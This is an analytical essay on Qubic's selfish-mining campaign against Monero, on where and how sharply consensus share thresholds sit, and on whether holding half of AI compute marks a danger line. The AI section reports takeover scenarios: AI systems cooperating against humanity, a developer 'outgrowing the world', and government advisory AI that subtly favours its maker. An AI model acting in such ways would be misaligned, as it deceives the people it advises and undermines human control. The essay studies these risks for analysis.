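*Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, by Suhyeon Lee and Hyeongyeong Kim, measures the whole campaign, from the start of August to 17 October. Monero sends each block reward to a new one-time address, so a block doesn't reveal who mined it. Lee and Kim identified Qubic's blocks in three ways.

The reward entry of each block has room for arbitrary data called the extra nonce, which Qubic's software filled in a recognisable pattern, with certain digits always zero. Lee and Kim used this pattern to label 13,000 blocks as Qubic's. Records that two members of the Monero community had collected by listening to Qubic's own network included 12,989 of these blocks, plus another 782 Qubic blocks that the pattern search had missed. Qubic also published its view keys, which let anyone see the payments that a Monero wallet has received.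 It did so only after the end of each week, so the keys could confirm past blocks but could not expose the pool in real time.

Lee and Kim attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic, an average share of 23.38%. They counted orphan blocks as well as accepted ones, which avoids the inflation that affected Qubic's own figure. The pool's share approached or exceeded 50% in some hours, but its daily and weekly shares never reached 51%. Even those hours are weak evidence of a temporary majority, because Monero's miners produce only about 30 blocks an hour, and a miner with 35% of the hashrate would find at least half of them by luck in about one hour out of 15.

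The method can miss orphan blocks, because nodes do not all receive or keep them. Lee and Kim ran their own node only from 29 September and relied on public nodes for the earlier weeks. The community's records listed 93 orphaned Qubic blocks that none of these nodes had. No similar list existed for other miners' orphans, so the remaining gaps probably make Qubic's share look too large. But Qubic later encrypted its internal messages, which may have hidden some secret blocks that it never released. Neither error is likely to be large enough to account for the difference between a quarter and a half. The study does not cover July, so the reported peak of 40% remains unconfirmed.

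### Why the campaign earned less than honest mining

Lee and Kim looked for selfish mining by searching for runs of at least four hours with two or more orphan blocks in every hour, and joined runs separated by short gaps. This gave ten periods, P1 to P10, totaling about 18 days. Qubic's average share during these periods was 28.33%.

The researchers also measured γ, the share of other miners' hashrate that builds on Qubic's block in a tie, by looking at ties between one Qubic block and one block from another miner. The weekly estimates were close to zero. Qubic's blocks carried earlier timestamps than their rivals but tended to reach other nodes later, as expected of a pool that publishes a block only after another miner has. Eyal and Sirer had feared that a clever operator might raise γ, but Qubic evidently did not manage to, even though Monero was a small target and the campaign lasted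 weeks.

With γ at zero, selfish mining is more profitable than honest mining only above one third of the hashrate. A pool with 28.33% finds about 283 of every 1,000 blocks and would lose 87 of them, or 31%. The other miners find 717 and would lose 114, or 16%. The pool would destroy more blocks than it lost, but it would lose a larger fraction of its own, so its predicted share of the accepted blocks is 24.6%. Qubic's actual share in the ten periods was 25.7%.

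The table shows five of the periods. The predictions come from Eyal and Sirer's formula with γ set to zero. Income is the number of Qubic's accepted blocks divided by the number the whole network would have produced at its normal rate.

| Period | Length | Qubic's hashrate share | Predicted share of accepted blocks | Actual share of accepted blocks | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 19 hours | 35.3% | 37.3% | 38.0% | 33.9% |
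| P2 | 4 hours | 38.3% | 44.0% | 28.0% | 30.8% |
| P3 | 11 hours | 33.8% | 34.2% | 35.9% | 35.5% |
| P8 | 10 days | 26.1% | 21.0% | 22.9% | 22.6% |
| P9 | 20 hours | 34.4% | 35.3% | 34.4% | 35.3% |
| All ten | 18 days | 28.3% | 24.6% | 25.7% | 25.1% |

In P1 and P3, Qubic's share of the accepted blocks was higher than its hashrate share. This is consistent with the theory, since it had more than a third of the hashrate in both periods. It was also lucky or well placed in ties, winning 49% of them in P1 and 60% in P3, when its hashrate alone would have won about a third. In P1 it still earned less than it would have by mining honestly, because the chain grew more slowly than normal during those 19 hours and Qubic had 38% of a smaller number of blocks. In P3 it earned more, by five or six blocks in 11 hours, which could easily be chance.

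In P2, by contrast, Qubic had its highest share of the hashrate but lost all 14 ties, and at six heights it mined two competing blocks on the same parent. Lee and Kim suspect that the pool had trouble coordinating its miners' jobs. Most of the total loss came from P8, the longest period, when Qubic had only about 26% of the hashrate. During P8 it also seems to have published its secret blocks earlier, before its lead fell to a single block, which avoids ties but gives up some chances to waste other miners' work.

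Selfish mining can still become profitable later if it lowers the difficulty. This is easier on Monero than on Bitcoin because Monero adjusts its difficulty continuously instead of every two weeks, so an attacker can alternate between selfish and honest mining and benefit sooner. Lee and Kim measured the effect by calculating what the difficulty would have been if blocks had kept arriving at the normal rate. The lower difficulty gave Qubic about 462 extra blocks in the gaps between the ten periods. Even so, across the periods and gaps it had 11,045 accepted blocks, 460 (4.0%) fewer than the 11,505 it could have expected from honest mining.

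This result depends on how one picks out the selfish periods, so Lee and Kim repeated the search with 80 combinations of settings. In every one, Qubic's share of income during those periods was below its share of the hashrate. Transaction fees were too small to matter, at under 3% of the block rewards.

### Monitoring and countermeasures

A selfish pool has to send jobs to its members, so an outsider can monitor them. Members of the Monero community connected their own nodes to Qubic's mining network, recorded its jobs and the solutions that came back, and matched them. When they had enough information to rebuild a hidden block, they tried to send it to Monero's nodes before Qubic released it. Honest miners who receive a hidden block early can build on it, which deprives the pool of its head start.

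Qubic responded by encrypting the solutions. The community broke the first, simple scheme, and Qubic then repeatedly changed its methods and keys and sent messages by different routes. Its most effective measure was to leave transactions out of the jobs it shared, so that nobody outside could rebuild the full block until Qubic published it. Lee and Kim observed that Qubic's network seemed to become more centralised as a result. They could not tell whether the community's efforts reduced Qubic's income, because the relays were not tied to any mechanism in Monero's protocol for coordinating its nodes.

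This contest also limits what can be inferred from the data about Qubic's strategy. When the pool published a block early, it may have been following a cautious rule or may have feared that someone else would publish the block first. Lee and Kim also had to rely on Qubic's own timestamps. They checked these against the jobs the pool sent out from late September and found an average delay of under six seconds and no sign of systematic falsification.

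Other defences would have changed the rules for choosing a branch. *Monero community input needed*, an appeal to users, proposed temporary checkpoints, published through the domain name system, that would tell mining pools which blocks to accept. The code had existed since 2014, but most large pools would have had to turn it on voluntarily. The appeal admitted that Monero's nodes would then no longer follow the chain with the most work, and that the scheme resembled a majority of miners colluding against a minority. The developer tevador proposed another rule, "Publish or Perish", which gives less weight to blocks that appear late. The proposal was gaining support in late August, according to Coinspeaker's *Monero Developers Discuss ‘Publish or Perish’ Proposal to Mitigate Qubic Attacks*. Lee and Kim note that such rules work only if nodes can judge reliably when a block is late.

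### What the prices suggest about motive

A pool that gives up 4% of its income for weeks probably wants something besides mining rewards. One possibility is a Goldfinger attack, in which the attacker profits when the target coin loses value. Monero's price fell by about 25% between 25 July and 15 August, according to ForkLog. But the price reached a two-month high after the 18-block reorganization, and Lee and Kim found that it ended their study period only 1.0% below where it started. Anyone who had bet against Monero would have profited only by closing the bet in time. Ivancheglo had predicted that the price would hold because people who want anonymity have no alternative.

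Publicity explains more of the evidence. Qubic named the attack in advance, advertised the result and chose Dogecoin as its next target within a week. Zawy (2025) called the campaign a costly advertising gimmick in *Qubic attack on Monero*, a post on a Bitcoin developers' forum. By one measure, though, it did not cost much. The 460 missing blocks, at about 0.6 coins each, were worth roughly $80,000 at Monero's price in mid-October, not counting whatever Qubic spent on bonuses.

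Qubic's token rose by 75% from 25 July to its August peak, but by 17 October it was 43.2% below its price on 1 August. The attention may therefore have helped people who sold in August, but it did little for those who kept their tokens. Prices are not enough to establish motive, because Monero and Qubic's token also moved with the rest of the market.

Qubic's share of the hashrate mattered less to Monero's users than the public debate suggested. Payments disappeared and many blocks were discarded while the pool had about a third of the hashrate or less. Deshe called the debate over whether it had reached 51% a distraction. He and Zawy both blamed Monero's reliance on ordinary processors instead of specialised machines.

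### Looking for selfish mining on other blockchains

Qubic admitted to selfish mining and published the keys to its wallets. When a miner hides it, researchers have to look for traces in the blockchain. *Twisted by the Pools* (2022) reports a statistical search of Bitcoin, Litecoin, Monacoin, Ethereum and Bitcoin Cash, which found the strongest signs of selfish mining in Monacoin and Bitcoin Cash. The Monacoin result matches a report from the Monacoin side of such an attack, which gives the method some credibility. The search also suggested that groups of miners were cooperating on all five coins, including two groups on Bitcoin.

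The test checks whether one miner finds several blocks in a row more often than its share would predict. A selfish pool tends to produce such runs because it releases several secret blocks together. But the runs can also have innocent causes. A large pool gets a head start on its own blocks, and its hashrate may rise for a few days without anyone noticing. *Profitable Manipulations of Cryptographic Self-Selection are Statistically Detectable* (2024) notes that the 2022 researchers acknowledged other possible explanations. *Undetectable Selfish Mining* (2023) points out that they also used only the accepted chain. This left out orphan blocks, which were the clearest sign of trouble on Monero.

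*Undetectable Selfish Mining* describes a strategy that produces orphan blocks in the same pattern as honest miners on a slower network. An observer would see more orphans than usual but couldn't tell from their pattern whether a selfish miner or slow connections had caused them. The strategy is profitable for a miner with 38.2% of the hashrate, a larger share than ordinary selfish mining requires.

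Single events are even harder to interpret. In March 2026, the mining pool Foundry won a two-block race on Bitcoin against two other pools, AntPool and ViaBTC, and mined seven blocks in a row (b10c, 2026, *two block reorg at height 941880*). A selfish pool could produce this sequence, but a pool with 30% of the hashrate would also mine seven or more blocks in a row by luck about once every six or seven weeks. One reader asked for the timestamps to check whether slow connections had caused the race.

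## What makes a share threshold sharp and what puts it in the right place

Monero users lost confirmed payments to a mining pool with about a third of the hashrate while the public argued over whether the pool had reached 51%. Half the hashrate is a real threshold on a proof-of-work blockchain, but in this case the harm began below it. How abruptly an outcome changes at a threshold is a separate question from whether harm begins there, and people often treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.

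### Two separate properties

Sharpness is how fast an outcome changes with share. One measure is the number of percentage points of hashrate over which an attacker's chance of success rises from 10% to 90%. With 40.5% of the hashrate, an attacker who starts six blocks behind has a 10% chance of catching up, and with 49.6% the chance is 90%, a range of about nine points. For an attacker who starts 600 blocks behind, the range is less than a tenth of a point. The threshold at one half is therefore about a hundred times sharper at 600 blocks than at six.

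A threshold is well placed for a given harm if it is close to s*, the smallest share at which an attacker can cause more of that harm than people are willing to tolerate. If the threshold is much higher than s*, an attacker can exceed the tolerated amount before anyone reacts. If it is much lower, people react to shares too small to cause that much harm.

*Selfish Mining in Multi-Attacker Scenarios* (2026) defines the profitability threshold as the smallest share of mining power at which a selfish miner's share of the revenue is at least as large as its share of mining power. This definition gives the threshold's position but not how steeply revenue rises beyond it. A threshold's sharpness can be determined by mathematics alone, but placing it also requires deciding which harm matters and how much of it is acceptable.

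All four combinations occur on proof-of-work blockchains:

- One half is sharp and well placed on a slow blockchain for someone worried about a payment buried under hundreds of blocks. An attacker with 49% of the hashrate has almost no chance of reversing it, and one with a lasting majority is certain to.
- One half is sharp but misplaced for someone worried about selfish mining. The power to rewrite deep history does jump there, but a pool can earn more than its share from one third or below.
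- One third is gradual but well placed for a pool that uses Eyal and Sirer's strategy and loses every tie. The excess reward begins there, though it is small at first.
- The 40% limit that GHash.io promised to respect is gradual and misplaced. Going from 39% to 41% raises the risk to a merchant who waits for six confirmations from 45% to 54%, by Rosenfeld's formula, and selfish mining became profitable well before that.

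A sharp threshold can be badly misplaced only when what changes abruptly at the threshold is not the harm people fear. This mistake is easy to miss because the proof behind the one-half threshold is correct, and people may extend their confidence in it to harms it doesn't cover.

### Where each harm begins

For reversals and excess rewards, the thresholds follow from formulas. Disruption is harder to pin down, because it depends on how other miners respond.

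An attacker who wants to stop a blockchain by brute force has to match the combined computing power of all other miners, so that it can add empty blocks faster than they add full ones. *BDoS* (Mirkin, Klages-Mundt and colleagues, 2019) describes a cheaper method. The attacker mines a block but publishes only its header, which proves that the block exists. If another miner then finds a competing block, the attacker releases its full block and starts a race that the other miner may lose. Every other miner's expected income falls, while its electricity bill stays the same. If profit margins are thin enough, each miner does best by switching off. Once they all have, the attacker can switch off too, and the blockchain stops.

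Mirkin and colleagues calculated that on 13 March 2020, when a Bitcoin miner could expect $1.47 for every dollar spent on electricity, an attacker with 21% of the hashrate could have made every miner who cared only about profit stop mining. The figure is lower when margins are thinner or miners can switch to another coin. The estimate is based on data on prices, hardware and electricity, not on a live attack. Miners who feared for the value of their machines might agree to keep mining at a loss, though Mirkin and colleagues argue that each would gain by stopping while the others continued.

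| Harm | Share at which it starts | What that share depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Certain reversal of a payment at any depth | 49.8% on a slow blockchain; 38.2% at one block per network delay | block speed, network delay, whether the attacker can keep its hashrate long enough |
| Likely reversal of a payment with six confirmations | 11% for a risk of 0.1%; 27% for a risk of 10%; 40% for roughly even odds | number of confirmations, the risk the merchant accepts |
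| Excess reward from selfish mining | 32.9% if the pool loses ties; 23.2% if miners choose at random; near zero if it wins them | tie-breaking share (γ), network delay, number of selfish miners, time until the difficulty adjusts, price of the coin |
| Disruption | about 28% on average in Monero's selfish-mining periods; an estimated 21% to halt Bitcoin in March 2020 | other miners' profit margins, their alternatives, how many confirmations users need |
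| Sabotage | the share needed for the chosen attack: 21% to scare miners off, one half to add only empty blocks; possibly none if the saboteur bribes miners | a gain from outside the coin, how far the price falls, how much money the saboteur will lose |

### How a line ends up in the wrong place

The table shows the most common mistake, which is applying the threshold for one harm to another. For example, an exchange that waits for six confirmations might feel safe because no miner has reached 51%.

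A threshold can also be correct for the right harm but only under conditions that people leave out when they repeat it. The one-third figure for selfish mining assumes that γ is zero and that every other miner is honest. *Blockchain Mining with Multiple Selfish Miners* (2021) found in simulations that the threshold falls as the number of selfish miners rises. The one-half figure assumes that blocks spread instantly. *Proof of Stake FAQs*, an old page from Ethereum's wiki, put the real limit at about 49.5% for Bitcoin and 46% for Ethereum, which then used proof of work and produced blocks much faster.

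The same page gives 33% as the limit when the network delay equals the block time, whereas Dembo and colleagues' formula gives 38.2% for one block per delay. The two figures are consistent if the page's block time counts only honest blocks. If honest miners alone find one block per delay, collisions halve the growth of their chain, so the attacker needs half of their hashrate, which is a third of the total. The two cases are physically nearly the same, and the five-point difference comes from whether the block time counts all blocks or only honest ones.

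A share threshold can fail badly if the share is measured against the wrong total. In 2020, Ethereum Classic's visible hashrate was about a hundredth of the hashrate that could switch to the coin, so an alarm set at 50%, or even 20%, of the visible total would have gone off only after an attack had begun.

Share also measures an actor's capability but not its intent. GHash.io passed half the hashrate and did not attack. A saboteur with a fifth of the hashrate and a large bet against the coin might be more dangerous than GHash.io was, so no single threshold can be right for both.

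### How the rules fix the line

Even blockchains that follow the longest chain do not all have the same threshold. In Chia, miners compete with storage space instead of computing power, and an attacker can try to extend every block in the tree at once, with a separate chance of success on each, so its secret branches grow faster. Dembo and colleagues proved that, even if the network delay is negligible, the attacker wins once its share of the storage exceeds 26.9%, which is 1/(1 + e), where e is about 2.718.

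The best-known limit of this kind is older than blockchains. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. Some may be traitors who send different messages to different people. When a commander sends an order to the lieutenants, all the loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order. If the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order. The generals stand for computers, some of which may fail or lie.

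Three generals cannot reliably coordinate if one is a traitor and their messages are unsigned. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that he heard "retreat". Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which of them is lying. He must obey if the commander is loyal, so he must attack whenever he receives that order. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander can therefore split them by giving them opposite orders.

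Lamport and colleagues extended this to larger groups. If some method let 3m generals withstand m traitors, three generals could use it to withstand one traitor, with each acting out the parts of m generals. That is impossible, so more than two thirds must be loyal. But if the generals can sign their messages, they can withstand any number of traitors. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants find out by showing each other the orders they received, and they fall back on a rule agreed in advance, such as retreating.

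In proof of stake, which Ethereum now uses, participants called validators lock up coins (their stake) and vote on blocks in proportion to it. A block becomes final, meaning that honest validators will never replace it, after validators with two thirds of the stake agree in each of two rounds of voting. Validators sign their votes, but Lamport and colleagues' result that signed messages make any number of traitors manageable doesn't apply here, because it assumes that a general can tell when a message is missing. On the internet, an honest vote that arrives late looks just like one that a traitor has withheld.

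eth2book.info's *Casper FFG*, a guide to Ethereum's voting rules, explains why this brings the one-third limit back. If f of the n validators may be faulty, the rest have to be able to decide after hearing from only n − f, because the faulty ones might stay silent. But the silent ones might be honest and merely slow, in which case f of the votes received come from faulty validators. Honest votes outnumber these only if n − 2f is more than f, so n must be more than 3f.

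One third is not the only line in Ethereum. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, from the project's own website, lists several:

- With more than 33% of the stake, an attacker can stop blocks from becoming final by not voting.
- With 34%, it can in theory make two conflicting histories final. It votes for both, and if half of the remaining 66% votes for each, both reach 67%. The attacker would have to control which validators receive which block, and would lose its entire stake.
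- With more than 50%, it can choose which blocks the network builds on, and so exclude transactions.
- With 66%, it can make its preferred history final without anyone's help, and rewrite the past.

The rules can even change the total stake. If blocks stop becoming final, Ethereum gradually destroys the stake of validators who are absent or vote against the majority, until those validators hold less than a third of what remains. An attacker with 35% who refuses to vote therefore eventually loses the power to block finality.

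Designers also move the threshold on purpose. In *Minimmit*, by Chou, Lewis-Pye and O'Grady (2025), a block becomes final after one round of voting instead of two, which saves time but requires fewer than a fifth of the validators to be faulty. In a simulation of 50 computers around the world, finalising a block took 220 milliseconds instead of 299. Chou and colleagues think the lower threshold is acceptable because modern networks have thousands of participants, so corrupting a large fraction of them would be extremely expensive. *Optimality and Trade-offs in Fast BFT SMR* (2026) proves that, for one class of fast voting systems, tolerating a full fifth is impossible, so the extra speed requires a lower threshold.

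Solana, another proof-of-stake blockchain, made a similar choice. Under its old rules, confirming a block took more than two thirds of the stake. According to Solana Foundation's *Alpenglow* (2026), the new rules went live on 21 October 2026. They make a block final after one round if 80% of the stake votes for it, or after two rounds at 60% each, and they tolerate 20% of malicious stake plus 20% offline. The remaining 60% is just enough to continue, and two conflicting blocks could both reach 60% only if at least a fifth of the stake voted twice. Chou and colleagues warn that the allowance for offline stake rests on assumptions about dishonest block proposers that can fail when messages arrive unpredictably late.

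### Arguments for keeping the line at one half

Defenders of the one-half line can say that it marks a difference in kind. As long as an attacker's share is below one half, a larger share only means that a merchant must wait longer for a payment to be safe, but above one half no wait is long enough. They can add that a public warning line should mark the point of catastrophe.

This is right about slow proof-of-work blockchains, and one half is the best single threshold for permanent loss of control. But an attacker with less than half can already make safety impractical. Against one with 45% of the hashrate, a cautious merchant on Bitcoin would have to wait nearly four days before accepting a payment. A complete halt of the chain is also among the worst harms, and if Mirkin and colleagues are right, an attacker with about a fifth of the hashrate could cause one when miners' profit margins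 are thin.

People also disagree about which harm is worst. According to crypto.news, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has backed replacing the network's voting rules with Minimmit. This would lower the share of faulty stake the network tolerates from 33% to 17%, but raise the share an attacker needs to finalise a false history alone from 67% to 83%. The share needed for censorship would stay at 50%. Buterin considers censorship worse than reversal, because reversing final blocks leaves proof of who did it and costs them their stake, while censorship leaves users to organise a response. Zanolini's *Why Ethereum Needs a Dynamically Available Protocol* makes clear that Ethereum's next protocol is still unsettled. On a proof-of-work blockchain, Buterin's ranking would not change the threshold, since a majority can both reverse and censor.

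Another argument for a higher threshold is that a lower one would raise alarms constantly. Bitcoin pools have at times been large enough to profit from selfish mining, but the predicted rush into selfish mining never came. Mirkin and colleagues wrote that nobody had observed elaborate strategic mining in practice. People learn to ignore constant warnings, and breaking up a pool that has done nothing wrong harms its members.

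The objection is strong against drastic responses at 25%, but it assumes that crossing a threshold must trigger a drastic response. A response that costs little can have a low threshold. Suppose that pausing deposits for a day costs an exchange $10,000, and that an attack like the first one on Ethereum Classic in 2020 would cost it $5.6 million. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of an attack that day is more than one in 560. The exchange can also consider evidence besides share, such as how many blocks the network orphans. If a pool has 30% of the hashrate, the exchange needs to check on it only occasionally when one block in 60 is orphaned, but has reason to require more confirmations at once when one in five is.

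The last argument for one half is that it is simple. A warning only helps if many people act on it together, and everyone understands "more than half" without agreeing on γ or the network delay. A pool accused of crossing a threshold that depends on such assumptions can dispute them. A headline about 32.9% would probably not alarm people as GHash.io's majority did in 2014. Similarly, according to Ethereum's documentation, recovering from a large attack would require users to agree on which history to follow.

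A simple number helps, but one third is nearly as simple, and Ethereum's users already treat it as a danger line. With a threshold of one half, a pool can also tell how large it can grow before anyone objects, which it could not do with a vaguer warning, and selfish mining is most profitable just below that size.

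## The argument from hashrate to AI compute

The case for treating half of the world's AI compute as a danger line copies the race between two branches of a blockchain. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Computing power sets the pace of the contest. A miner with more hashrate finds blocks faster, and an AI developer with more compute can run more experiments, train larger systems and operate more copies of them.
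2. What counts is an actor's power relative to all its rivals together. A miner with 40% of the hashrate will lose a long race against a hundred small miners who all extend the same branch.
3. An actor with more power than the rest combined can override them, as a majority miner replaces everyone else's blocks.
4. The danger therefore begins at one half of the world's AI compute.

Selfish mining suggests a different argument, which doesn't require anyone to override the rest of the network. A pool with well under half of the hashrate can earn more than its share of the rewards, and Eyal and Sirer expected such a pool to attract members until it had a majority. If an AI developer could also get more out of its compute than its share would suggest, and could spend the extra return on more compute, its lead would start growing long before it held half of all compute. The dangerous threshold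 would then be below one half, at the share where the extra return begins.

### Support for the premises

The idea that compute sets the pace is most plausible if AI systems can do the work of people, because compute then determines the size of the workforce. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, describes a scenario in which a developer builds a system around 2036 that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system would take far more compute than running it, so the developer could use the same machines to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more machines. On these assumptions, twice the compute means twice the workforce, though better algorithms would also enlarge it.

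The same post argues that "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans," which seems to support comparing one side with all the others combined. But this doesn't show that a company with 51% of the compute could defeat companies with the other 49%. The argument is a reply to people who expect a balance of power if many companies and governments have AI, and it assumes that AI systems everywhere cooperate against humanity. It would be the same if one company ran all the systems or if fifty companies ran 2% each.

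80,000 Hours comes nearer to the premise about overriding everyone else. Its problem profile describes how a company or country with a monopoly on advanced AI might "outgrow the world" and become richer than everyone else combined. If it kept growing faster than the rest, it would eventually hold more than 99% of all resources. This scenario depends on the growth rate rather than on passing one half. An actor whose resources doubled every year relative to everyone else's would go from 51% to 99% in under seven years, and from 10% to 99% in about ten. 80,000 Hours describes the calculation as naive and mentions many complications.

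### Who has warned about a majority of compute

A fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours presents a majority of compute as a sign of trouble. Two American companies, Apex AI and Paradox AI, plan a merger that would give them 60% of the compute used to train and run AI systems in the United States. The president proposes blocking the merger, but the proposal is quietly dropped after a government council's economic models predict collapse if he does. The council's AI systems all run on Apex's technology and subtly favour the company.

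Apex defeats the president because the government already depends on its systems for advice. That dependence could arise at a much smaller share than the 60% that makes the merger look alarming.

Other writers on AI and power look mainly at factors other than the share of compute. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* focuses on a project whose AI systems get far ahead of its rivals' and whose leaders demand exclusive access to them. Stead and Hobbs discuss hardware but don't set a limit.

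No published argument seems to treat a majority of AI compute as the equivalent of a 51% attack. Gonka's founders reason from Bitcoin to AI chips, but only to recommend open networks. Vitalik Buterin comes closest, in his essay "My techno-optimism" (Fortune, 2023). Coinlive, summarising what appears to be the same essay, reports that he called AI fundamentally different from other technologies and then described Ethereum's efforts to remain decentralised. One of these is to prevent any single codebase from controlling more than half of the proof-of-stake network. Prysm, once the dominant program, had fallen from over 70% to under 45%, which Buterin attributed to deliberate coordination and not to the market.

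The one-half limit appears alongside a warning about AI, but it concerns which software validators run, not who owns their coins. In Coinlive's summary, Buterin doesn't propose anything similar for AI compute. According to Unchained, he objects that many plans for AI involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power."

Buterin also looks at how control is divided within a group, not just the group's share. ForkLog reports that he considers Lido, a pool with 24% of all coins staked on Ethereum, no threat because it spreads decisions among its members and relies on many independent operators. By the same reasoning, a company that held a quarter of the world's AI compute and answered to one chief executive would be more worrying than a loose alliance with the same share.

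### Who uses AI compute and who owns it

No company is close to using half of the world's AI compute. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using 10–15% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together were using 15–20%. Even with Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI (now SpaceXAI) included, the total was probably under half. The rest probably goes to smaller developers, freely downloadable models, and other kinds of AI such as social media recommendation systems.

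Epoch's more detailed estimates, published in September 2026 in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, also describe December 2025. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. By December 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but chips take time to install. Epoch's main estimate is that 16 million were running, assuming a three-month delay. With a six-month delay, the figure is about 12 million. The last two columns of the table show Epoch's central estimates divided by these totals.

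| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |
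| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% | 51% |

Whether the five leading developers had a majority thus depends partly on how long it takes to install a chip. The 51% figure is probably slightly too high, because a six-month delay would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, which Epoch derives from the chips their parent companies bought. Allowing for this brings the five to about 47%.

The answer also depends on which compute counts. OpenAI and DeepMind together had about 21% of the 16 million. If the contest is only among the five leading developers, and chips used to recommend videos are excluded, the same two had 54%. Miners on one blockchain, by contrast, agree on what they are competing for, although machines from other blockchains can join them.

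Ownership is more concentrated than use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI has also put their share at about two thirds. Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two thirds, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's data. Epoch puts Meta's holdings at about a tenth of the world total, so those three could own at most about 61%, even if Oracle owned nothing.

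### When a majority might appear

Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic would together control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, he measured compute by the electrical power it needs. Each company had about two gigawatts or less at the start of 2026, and he expected each to have more than five by the end of the year. He said they were taking about 30% of the capacity added worldwide in 2026 and would take 40–50% in 2027. The newest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so a company that buys mostly new chips gains computing power faster than it gains gigawatts.

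Patel expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. If OpenAI and Anthropic together take 30% of the additions in 2026 and 45% in 2027, they will need about 62% in 2028 to have half of the three-year total. The better efficiency of the 2028 chips would lower this requirement a little, while compute installed before 2026 would raise it.

The two companies would have to outbid everyone else for that capacity. A megawatt of compute now costs $10–15 million a year, and Patel thinks they would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to get around 70% of what the world adds in 2028. They could afford it if they kept earning far more per megawatt than other users. He said regulators could prevent this by stopping them from releasing their best models, and Google, Meta and Amazon could prevent it by refusing to sell so much compute.

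Epoch AI gives a simpler illustration. If the two companies had 20% of the world's compute in May 2026, and their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. They would pass half in mid-2029, slightly later than Patel's date. Epoch calls this calculation naive. As their share grows, their growth depends more and more on total chip production, and spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

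Both calculations count two competitors together. If each had 50 gigawatts at the end of 2028, as the podcast's host suggested, and the world had about 200, each would have about a quarter of the world's capacity in watts.

### What AI developers share with mining pools

A mining pool's operator directs machines that belong to its members, and an AI developer often directs chips that belong to someone else. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud companies own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Together, these two developers use about a fifth of the world's AI compute but own almost none. Google owns about a quarter of the total, but DeepMind probably uses less than half of that, and Google rents some of the rest to Anthropic, one of DeepMind's main competitors. Epoch therefore records ownership separately, in *AI Chip Owners*.

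For a mining pool, the share that matters is the hashrate its operator controls. The same principle favours counting AI compute by who uses it, since the developer decides what the chips work on. But several companies can share control of the same chip. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and OpenAI may be unable to move those chips to its own research. Epoch thinks this compute could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Including it would raise OpenAI's share of the 16 million from 11% to about 14%.

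A cloud company also has control that a pool member lacks, because it owns thousands of chips in one place and can refuse to renew a contract. A single miner who leaves a pool hardly changes anything. In the short term, though, an AI developer's position is more secure than a pool operator's. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute under long contracts, while GHash.io's members could have moved their machines at any time.

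Two large holders can also act together. Two pools with 30% of the hashrate each could jointly carry out a majority attack, and a merger between two AI developers would combine their compute in the same way. A government could combine the compute of more developers. In the 80,000 Hours scenario, the US government puts all American AI development under a single council. Patel estimated that about 70% of the power capacity now being installed for AI is in the United States and less than 10% in China. Such a council would therefore probably control a majority of the world's AI compute at its creation or soon after, which could not have been predicted from the companies' individual shares.

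Capacity can also change hands quickly. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by its rival xAI, which had computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. By Epoch's estimates, that was about half of what xAI had been using at the end of 2025 and a quarter of what Anthropic had. Anthropic also rented part of a second data centre, Colossus 2, and agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the two. Qubic attracted Monero's miners in much the same way, by offering them better pay.

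But AI chips are harder to rent at short notice than hashrate on NiceHash, because much less of the supply is uncommitted. Patel says that customers contract for most AI compute well before it is built. The attacker who rewrote part of Ethereum Classic's blockchain in 2020 rented a majority of the hashrate for half a day, and the coin's defenders didn't notice in time, whereas Anthropic's agreement was public within weeks.

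A developer can also redirect chips it already has. Patel estimates that a typical developer uses about 60% of its compute for research and training and 40% for inference. If it stopped serving customers for a month, it could raise its research and training compute by two thirds without changing its share of the world's compute. It would lose a great deal of revenue, so it would probably do this only in an emergency or if it thought it was about to pull ahead.

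### Possible counterparts to selfish mining

The argument from selfish mining carries over only if an AI developer can gain more from its compute than its share would suggest. The most obvious way is to reinvest revenue, as Patel describes. A developer pays $10–15 million a year for a megawatt of compute and uses it to serve customers. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from each such megawatt. The developer spends the difference on training better models, which let it earn still more per megawatt, and it can then outbid its rivals for the next data centre.

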